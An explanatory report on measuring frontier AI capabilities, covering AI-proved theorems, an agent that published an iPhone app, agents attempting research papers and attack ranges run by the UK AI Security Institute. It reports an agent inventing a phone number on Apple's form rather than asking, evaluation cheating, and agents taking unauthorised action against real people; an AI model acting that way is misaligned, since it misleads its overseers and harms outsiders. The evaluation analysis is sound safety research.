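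By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Those results are probably correct if the formal statements match the problems. The rest are claims that an expert still needs to read. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

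Other mathematicians disagreed about the quality of the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Buzzard looked at thirty in his own field and found only seven relevant. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

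OpenAI says the model also failed on thousands of problems, but has not published them, and Sutherland thinks it should. If there were at least 2,000 failures, the model made progress on less than 16% of the problems it attempted, even counting partial solutions. Several mathematicians also suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because they were so specialised or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, those results are weaker evidence than solutions to Bloom's fixed list, because a model that chooses its own questions can choose ones it can answer.

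OpenAI had made a more prominent claim on 8 September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions always remain well behaved is a famous open problem, and OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the solution took 88 hours to develop and 17 more to formalise and verify. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the researchers' blog Computational Complexity, notes that OpenAI wrote up the whole result in Lean.

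The origin of the ideas is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same problem and posted their own results that day. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. The allegation, if true, would make the result weaker evidence of the model's own ability, but it would not affect whether the proof is correct. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement criticising OpenAI for announcing the result without taking time to write it up properly or cite earlier work. Infobae still described the solution as controversial in late November.

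### The Riemann hypothesis

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best checked of the major claims and the least understood. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a set of trivial exceptions. This would mean that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they can be. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, and said that he and Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof.

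Alpöge did not publish a version for people to read, because the machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting and found a substitute for a step that fails for whole numbers. He credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end, but admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

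Anyone could still check the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement published a day later, goes through Buzzard's four questions and certifies that the proof is correct. The formal statement came from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already examined it. It is one line long, so a mathematician can check it without reading the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

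Sutherland ran his own tests and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions. The second result matters because he used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with the flaw that Trail of Bits found, and a proof that exploited the flaw would have needed an extra assumption. According to Xataka, Sutherland puts the chance that something is wrong at approximately zero.

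Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The checks support the claim only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. No journal had published the proof by 22 November. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on that date. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the methods for his colleagues.

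The proof is weaker as evidence of what Claude can do by itself. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge guided the research and that his announcement did not specify the version of Claude. Without the number of failed attempts and the cost, there is no success rate to compare with Astra's on the Erdős problems.

### From mathematics to risk

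A model that can prove new theorems may also be more dangerous, because some of the skills it needs apply to other tasks. Astra worked for 41 hours without help to solve problem 571. A model has to choose an approach, give up on dead ends and find its own mistakes to do that, and it would need much the same skills for a complicated cyberattack. Two OpenAI researchers discussed in an interview with Scientific American how a system that can write complex proofs might help lead to artificial general intelligence.

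Some mathematics is also directly useful to attackers, because encryption depends on certain problems being hard. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography among the areas where OpenAI says Astra produced new results. Willison mentions that Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to find cryptographic weaknesses a few days before OpenAI's August announcement.

The opposing view is that mathematics suits AI unusually well. A proof checker helps developers train models, and it also makes an unreliable model useful. If a model has a one-in-three chance of proving a theorem, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%, and the checker identifies the correct proof. Without a checker, the user would have ten answers, most of them wrong, and no easy way to tell which were correct.

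In a biology laboratory, an experiment can take weeks and then fail without showing why, so ten attempts are expensive and each gives the model little information. Real projects also rarely begin with a precise question. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds the crucial intermediate statements in his work much harder to discover than to prove. Their benchmark supplies the statement to be proved, so it tests only part of what a researcher does.

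How far success in mathematics carries over to another field probably depends on how quickly people in that field find out they are wrong. Hacking is fairly close to mathematics in this respect, because an attack either works or fails and the attacker can practise on a private copy of the software. Machine-learning research is less close, since its experiments produce a score but use up computing time. Work on biological weapons is much further from mathematics. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore a good reason to expect rapid progress in hacking, but a much weaker guide to biology, where evaluators need to test practical skills directly.

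## An iPhone app built and published by an AI agent

Most paid work can't be checked by software the way a mathematical proof can, and it depends on websites, forms and other people. To see how AI handles such work, some researchers give an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) one long, real task and study what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this an open-world evaluation. In their first one, an agent had to write an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They ran the full test once, and the agent succeeded.

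The app came from the first experiment in CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a series run by researchers from universities, government, companies and non-profits.

### Why test outside a benchmark

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate what a model can do. A computer can grade only tasks that are precisely specified, and developers can train a model on any task specified that precisely. The model may then do well on tasks that resemble the test without improving at messier work. On SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, the people who maintain the software would reject many of the solutions that pass the automatic tests.

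Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent that could do the job may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated visitors. Evaluators can help an agent past such an obstacle in one test, but not in hundreds. They also can't afford to run hundreds of very long tasks. An Anthropic researcher spent about $20,000 having Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run.

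A benchmark average describes a typical attempt. Someone forecasting AI capabilities may care more about the best case, meaning what an agent can do with a large budget and some help with incidental problems.

Five features help to identify an open-world evaluation, though no single one is decisive: it takes place in the real world, with live services and users; its tasks would take a person days or weeks; it has only a few tasks; people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested; and the result depends mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs rather than on a single score. Kapoor and colleagues include the C compiler, for example, although the agents built it in a closed test environment.

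Another case is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the firm Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent lost money at first. A later version made a weekly profit, but Wall Street Journal journalists still talked it into giving away its stock. An arithmetic test on prices and inventory would probably have missed that weakness.

### The run

For the app, Kapoor and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a harness that can control a web browser and work on a task for days. They gave the agent extensive control of a virtual Mac, along with accounts for email, code storage and Apple's developer services. The app could be simple because the researchers were more interested in the process of publishing it. The agent had to obtain signing certificates, prepare screenshots, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and deal with its reviewers.

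The set-up took about eight hours of work and $50 of computation. Two dry runs exposed faults in it, and the researchers stopped both before submission to avoid adding test apps to Apple's queue. They also told the agent that it was being tested and that avoidable requests for help would count against it. Knowing this could spoil a test of a model's honesty, but Kapoor and colleagues think it matters less for a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown it is able to, whether or not it knew about the test.

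In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later without substantive objections.

The run cost about $1,000, including $25 for building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set it to check every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty. Partway through the wait, without being told to, it started passing these checks to helper agents and keeping shorter notes, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

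The published app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and its App Store page includes a screenshot with obvious formatting errors. The agent also entered a phone number reserved for use in fiction on Apple's form instead of asking the researchers for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers noticed the fake number only when they reviewed the logs.

### Counting the help

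People intervened five times during the run. They restarted OpenClaw after a crash and approved the app's release, as Apple's policy required. Two more interventions involved signing in, according to Kapoor and colleagues' earlier essay of the same title. Apple's software blocks simulated mouse clicks on sensitive prompts, such as those for two-factor authentication, so a person had to respond to them.

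Kapoor and colleagues blame the agent only for the fifth. They had already given it the credentials for the developer account, but it could not find them and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the old credentials. The agent then found a stored access key and used that instead of signing in again. The researchers call this a lapse of memory rather than a lack of ability, since the agent recovered once prompted.

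The right count depends on the question. All five count if the question is whether the agent could have published the app entirely alone. Someone assessing the model and its harness together might count two, because OpenClaw's crash was a failure of that system. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that attributing the crash to infrastructure was a judgement call. Their own count of one is reasonable if the question is how many of the model's own mistakes required help.

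That count leaves out the phone number, because the agent made one up instead of asking for the real one. Asking might have counted against it, and Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions encouraged it to hide the problem. A count of interventions is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent works alone unless someone also checks what the agent did without asking for help.

### What one success shows

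The run shows that an agent could take a simple app through Apple's process in early 2026 with a person on call, but not how often this would work. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten would probably have produced this result, but one that succeeds one time in five could have produced it too. With a single success, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%.

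One run per model also isn't enough to rank models, because if another company's model had failed on its only attempt, the difference might have been luck. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and say such tests are useful for finding out what an agent can do but not for comparing agents.

*The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test designed to measure the reliability of AI agents. The test checks the records an agent leaves behind, rather than the agent's own account of its work, and measures whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of doing so.

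A company that wants to publish its customers' apps needs that kind of reliability, but a spammer doesn't. If each attempt costs $25 and one in ten succeeds, a published app costs the spammer $250, plus a small amount for checking on the attempts. Best-case results therefore matter more for this kind of misuse than for ordinary use.

Kapoor and colleagues described their dry runs and released their logs, so they are harder than most to accuse of publishing only successes. They surveyed similar experiments and found that almost all had omitted something important, such as a record of human help or a clear statement of what was being measured.

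Kapoor and colleagues admit that a single-run test is easy to dismiss as unscientific. They reply that the standard conditions that make benchmarks repeatable also make them unlike real work, and that an agent's logs contain far more information than a pass or fail. This is a good defence of studying the run closely. A score would not have shown the invented phone number or the cheaper way of checking on Apple, though the logs of one successful run can't provide a success rate.

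Their six recommendations would make such runs easier to interpret. Evaluators should state what ability they are measuring. The C compiler impressed people who wanted to know whether agents could keep working productively on a long project, but disappointed people who wanted a good compiler. Evaluators should also record when, why and how anyone stepped in, and analyse and publish the logs so that others can check their conclusions. A second agent could watch the run as it happens, and might have caught the phone number in time. The remaining recommendations are to do dry runs first and report the cost.

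Kapoor and colleagues also encourage evaluators to report success rates over repeated attempts when they can afford to. The researchers could probably have afforded some repeats here, since ten apps would have cost about $250 to build and submit, and checking once a day would have cost far less than checking every five minutes. A better reason not to repeat the full test is that Apple's staff would have had to review ten more test apps. But the researchers could still have repeated the work up to the point of submission to measure how consistently the agent got that far.

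### The warning to Apple

Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team about the result four weeks before first publishing it. Security researchers often give companies similar notice so they have time to fix a flaw in their software. The concern here was spam, since eight hours of preparation would hardly deter someone who could set up an agent once and then use it to submit thousands of apps.

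Kapoor and colleagues do not report a reply from Apple. They cite reports that App Store reviews had become slower, possibly because more developers were using coding agents, although the number of apps published was still well below its 2016 peak. This is weak evidence of the problem they warned about. Developers who write apps with AI help but submit them themselves would also lengthen the queue, and the number of published apps excludes spam that Apple rejects.

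Getting one app approved also doesn't show that an agent could get thousands approved. Apple could limit submissions from each account or look for batches of similar apps. The agent never had to respond to a rejection, so its ability to deal with a suspicious reviewer remains untested. Still, Apple received the warning with almost no effort, and the run was enough reason to check whether its review process could cope, though not enough to ban apps written with AI.

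### Two research papers

Princeton University, where several of the researchers work, reported in May 2026 that CRUX had completed several experiments and planned a new one every one to two months. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment, which tested agents on the much harder task of answering the main question of an AI research paper that had not yet been published.

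The team obtained research questions from the researchers who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's internal numbers. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers marked the agents' work as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

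Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for experiments. Both used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed a fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the engineering for the research.

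The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents had dropped those ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried a few possible warning signs, found that none worked, and concluded that no such sign could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

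The AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues built into the set-up never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of review, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both had more than half of their budget for running the model left at the end.

Twelve colleagues made predictions before the experiment. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical problems expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, but the agents solved every technical problem except the fault in OpenClaw.

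To check whether the set-up had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent managed its budget differently, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, but it also ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing new. OpenClaw therefore probably did not cause the failures. However, two questions are a very small sample, and the agents might have done better on research that needs less originality.

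The judges may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly without human help, and they released the reviews so that others could judge. But both papers exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, an objective fault that would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

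Kirgis and colleagues contrast these results with the iPhone app and conclude that agents are much better at engineering than at open-ended research. That is probably right, but the app and the papers were also judged by very different standards. Apple's reviewers passed an app with a broken switch and a false phone number, whereas the papers' reviewers were experts who had spent months on the same questions. A professional app designer might have rejected the breathing app too.

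The models in these tests are also older than GPT-6 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

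## A simulated network attack completed in three of ten attempts

Kapoor and colleagues ran their iPhone test only once, so it could not give a useful success rate. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has given several models ten attempts each at another long task, attacking a simulated company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of its ten attempts. Ten attempts are still very few, and the result also depends on how much computing power each attempt can use.

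### The range and the results

A cyber range is a practice network for security testing. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles where the model has to find a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. These puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real attack requires dozens of steps in a row.

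Nobody monitors the range's network, it has no defensive software, and setting off an alert carries no penalty for the model. The model also starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it.

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished the range. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment, and no model had finished it before.

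In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the logs before counting a completion as evidence of ability.

### Why partial progress gives warning

If AISI had counted only completions, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that fails at the first step. The number of steps completed distinguishes the two models, and it can increase substantially before any model finishes the attack.

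To see why, suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that a model stops at the first step it fails. If its chance of passing each step is q, its chance of finishing is q³², and the average number of steps it completes is q + q² + … + q³².

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
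| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

When the chance of success at each step rises from 80% to 90%, the average number of steps completed more than doubles. The chance of finishing is still only 3.4%, so ten attempts would produce no completions about 70% of the time. An evaluator who recorded only completions would probably see no difference between these two models. If the chance per step rises a few more percentage points, completions become common.

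This simplified version treats all steps as equally hard, though real steps vary in difficulty. Under that assumption, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a 22% chance of finishing, and an average of 22 steps to a 46% chance. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both finished less often than the corresponding rate, although with ten attempts the difference could be luck.

The failed attempts suggest another explanation. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps, 96 of them in its three completions. Its seven failures therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average of 16. This would make sense if the range had a few hard steps near the middle and became easier after them. A model's average could then stay at 16 for a long time, or completions could appear suddenly once a model got past those steps.

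A model that gets stuck on one step of an attack may still be capable of the later steps. In Cooling Tower, the first checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude from its failure that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

A partial score is good evidence that full completions may follow, but it doesn't predict well when they will. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so anyone who took an average of 16 steps as a warning had about two months before a model finished the range. That is enough time to install overdue security updates, but probably not to replace an old network.

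Access to the first model that finishes the simulated attack may be restricted, which would give defenders more time. In July, AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to The Last Ones, an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough, and the lag may be longer than usual because Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend. In a joint test with its American counterpart, AISI found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, trailed the leading closed models from American companies.

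### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts give an estimated success rate of 30%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 7% to about 65%. The lower end is the rate at which three or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally unlikely.

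If a model's true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all ten attempts is (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance falls to 2.5% when p is about 31%, so a model with no successes in ten attempts might still complete the attack nearly a third of the time.

| Model | Completions of The Last Ones | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
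| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

The newer checkpoint finished twice as often as the first, but this alone is weak evidence of improvement. If the two checkpoints were equally good, nine successes in twenty attempts would split six to three or more unevenly between them about 37% of the time. This is the p-value of Fisher's exact test, which researchers usually want below 5%. AISI would have needed more than forty attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

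The newer checkpoint is probably better anyway, because it also finished Cooling Tower. The difference between its six completions and Opus 4.6's zero is also unlikely to be luck (p-value of about 1%).

The equal scores of GPT-5.5 and the first checkpoint are just as uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Both models completed the attack three times, which fits that claim. But one could easily be twice as likely as the other to finish, and ten attempts each would often fail to show the difference.

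One genuine completion is enough to show that Mythos Preview can finish the range. The intervals estimate only how often it would do so on the same network under the same conditions. They do not account for differences between networks, and AISI had only two ranges.

### When repeated attempts help an attacker

An attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success, or pass@k, is therefore:

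pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 30%, the chance of at least one success is 51% in two attempts, 83% in five and 97% in ten. These figures are uncertain because p is. The chance of at least one success in five attempts is only about 30% if p is 7%, but more than 99% if p is 65%. Three successes in ten are therefore compatible with an attacker who usually fails in all five attempts and with one who almost always succeeds at least once.

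Independence is a strong assumption. If a model finishes 60% of its attempts on half of all networks and can never finish on the other half, its average success rate is still 30%. But five attempts at one randomly chosen network give only a 49% chance of at least one success, because all five will fail if the model can't handle that network. Retries help when failures come from bad luck, such as a poor early choice that the model would not make every time, but not when the model lacks something it needs.

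Sometimes an earlier attempt makes the next one easier. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, describes an AI model that saved time and money by building on a different model's earlier progress. In such cases the formula gives too low a figure.

On a defended network, a failed attempt can also make the next one harder, because it may set off an alarm that leads the defenders to remove the attacker's access and fix the weakness. Suppose half of all failures shut the attacker out permanently. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt then has a 46% chance of succeeding within five attempts, and further attempts add almost nothing. If every failure shuts the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%.

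How much a success rate of three in ten matters depends on the attacker. A spy who wants one particular ministry's files may have spent months getting in and can't risk a failed attempt that gets detected. A criminal gang that will take money from any small firm can move on to another after a failure, so a model with that success rate would suit it well. The Last Ones is closer to the gang's situation, because a failed attempt doesn't affect the next one.

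### How the computing budget changes the score

AISI measures computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every turn, so token use grows quickly on long tasks. Each attempt at The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that no model finished the range on a budget below 30 million. At 2.5 million tokens, the limit AISI uses to compare models over time, all four results in the table above would have been zero.

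This also limits how much retries help. The 83% chance of finishing at least once in five attempts assumes that each attempt has a full budget, which means up to 500 million tokens in total. Splitting 100 million tokens across ten attempts would leave 10 million for each, and on AISI's evidence none of them would finish.

AISI had begun to study budgets with the security company Irregular. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each organisation tested models from before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

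Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points from 25 times the budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, another 25 points would take a budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

AISI notes that the study covered only cyber tasks and could not fully separate the effect of better models from that of the harness. It adds that the samples were large enough to show that more tokens help, but too small to measure the success rates precisely.

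*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to seven benchmarks. The researchers, all at AISI, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model made five attempts at each task without feedback and five with feedback on whether its answers were correct. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and a summary replaced its earlier work when the record grew too long. For the other two benchmarks, The Last Ones and a set of 71 cyber puzzles, the researchers reused earlier results from a partly different group of models.

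This is how much the average score rose between the usual budget (or the top of the usual range) and the new limit:

| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget in tokens | New limit in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
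| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. Some gains were small because evaluators already use generous budgets. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%, whereas the gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points started from a much larger budget. HealthBench is the exception, since hundreds of times the usual budget made almost no difference. AISI attributes the difference to feedback, with extra computing helping most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and little where feedback is weak.

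The cyber results fit this explanation. On the 71 puzzles, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still completing more steps at 100 million tokens. The exceptions were the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed unable to get any further, and Mythos Preview, which levelled off at a high average that was still short of completion. In April, AISI found that the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and expected further gains beyond that. The later curve comes from the newer checkpoint and only five attempts, so it is unclear whether the model had reached its limit.

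McFadyen and colleagues also tested different ways of dividing the same total budget. Making ten short attempts instead of one long one raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts, because hard problems need sustained work. A 32-step network attack is more like a FrontierMath problem than a question from Humanity's Last Exam.

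Feedback also made repeated attempts more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, they raised the score by 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not. An evaluator who provides this feedback may overstate how useful a model is in fields where answers are hard to check. The feedback is fairly realistic for cyber tests, because a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

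Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that they solved harder tasks more consistently, while their token use improved less regularly. A low fixed budget therefore becomes more misleading with each generation. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, the task length at that success rate rises to about 14 hours. For models from the past year, the trend in task length is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

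Evidence from outside AISI supports only part of this. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, but finds no consistent trend in how much models gain from each extra token. Newer models may therefore get further mainly because they can keep working productively for longer.

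### How much a safety test should spend

AISI concludes that capability is a curve and not a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is a lower bound on capability. This leaves open how far along the curve a safety test should go.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks current tests stop much too early. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) points out that safety tests typically spend less than $100, although a determined state could easily spend $10 million running a model. He adds that an ability that costs $1 million to bring out today might cost $100 next year, so expensive tests show which abilities will soon be cheap to bring out and give people time to prepare. In the abstract of a conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposes that companies' safety frameworks account for realistic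 high-budget use.

On AISI's cyber tasks in March, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, $100 would pay for about ten attempts and $10 million for about a million. No evaluator is going to run that many, and Brown suggests projecting the results of smaller tests to larger budgets.

Projection is difficult for the tasks that matter most. An evaluator who tested The Last Ones at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would see no completions, and extrapolating from those results would give zero at 100 million. The number of completed steps would give a better projection because it starts rising at smaller token budgets. Even then, the trend cannot continue indefinitely. At AISI's illustrative 5.4 points per doubling, the 20 doublings between $10 and $10 million would add more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. Brown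 says the only sure way to learn what a model can do after a month of work is to run it for a month.

Cost becomes a limit well before that. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running one public leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average, so the total was high mainly because there were so many attempts. The same source describes a study in which the cost of the same tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the agent was configured. To estimate a 30% success rate to within about ten percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly 80 attempts, which on The Last Ones could use 8 billion tokens.

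Evaluators are also short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so more money would not solve the problem unless companies also gave them more access.

Better planning can reduce the cost. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that stops repeating a task once its success rate is clear. In AISI's tests, which used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing, the program saved between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts. The savings would be much smaller for a range with only ten attempts, because ten attempts rarely make the success rate clear. Stopping early is also most dangerous when successes are rare, since the evaluator may be looking for a single success.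 The program therefore requires more data when the estimated rate falls below 1%.

Larger budgets also make tests riskier, because they give agents more time to take unauthorised action outside the test. In 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its tests.

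Running every test at $10 million would be too expensive, but testers should choose a budget based on who might misuse the model rather than on what is customary. Results at low budgets show what an amateur or small criminal group could do, and results at high budgets show what a state could do. But a state with $10 million could also hire skilled hackers, so the important question for a state is how much more it would gain by spending the money on the model instead.

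METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, offers a way to study that question. It plots the scores of agents and people against their cost in the same units (METR, 2026). METR expects that on most tasks today, agents improve quickly at first and then level off sooner than people do. If that holds for hacking, AI will help attackers with small and medium budgets most, and a test at $10 million will matter less than Brown suggests. His point about falling prices still applies, but much of the fall would come from newer models, which evaluators can test separately.

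The Frontier Model Forum's advice to match realistic adversaries and leave a margin therefore applies to budgets too, and the margin should allow for computing getting cheaper while the model is on sale. If the curve clearly flattens below a realistic attacker's budget, the evaluator can stop there. AISI is working on a similar idea, which it calls a minimum informative budget. Irregular recommends looking at the cost per success, which falls at first as longer attempts begin to succeed, then rises once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that will fail. The lowest point is a good estimate of where an attacker who cares about money would stop, but a determined attacker would go further. A rise from 5% to 30%, as in AISI's example, could move a model across a capability threshold such as those OpenAI sets for cyber.

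### Defended networks

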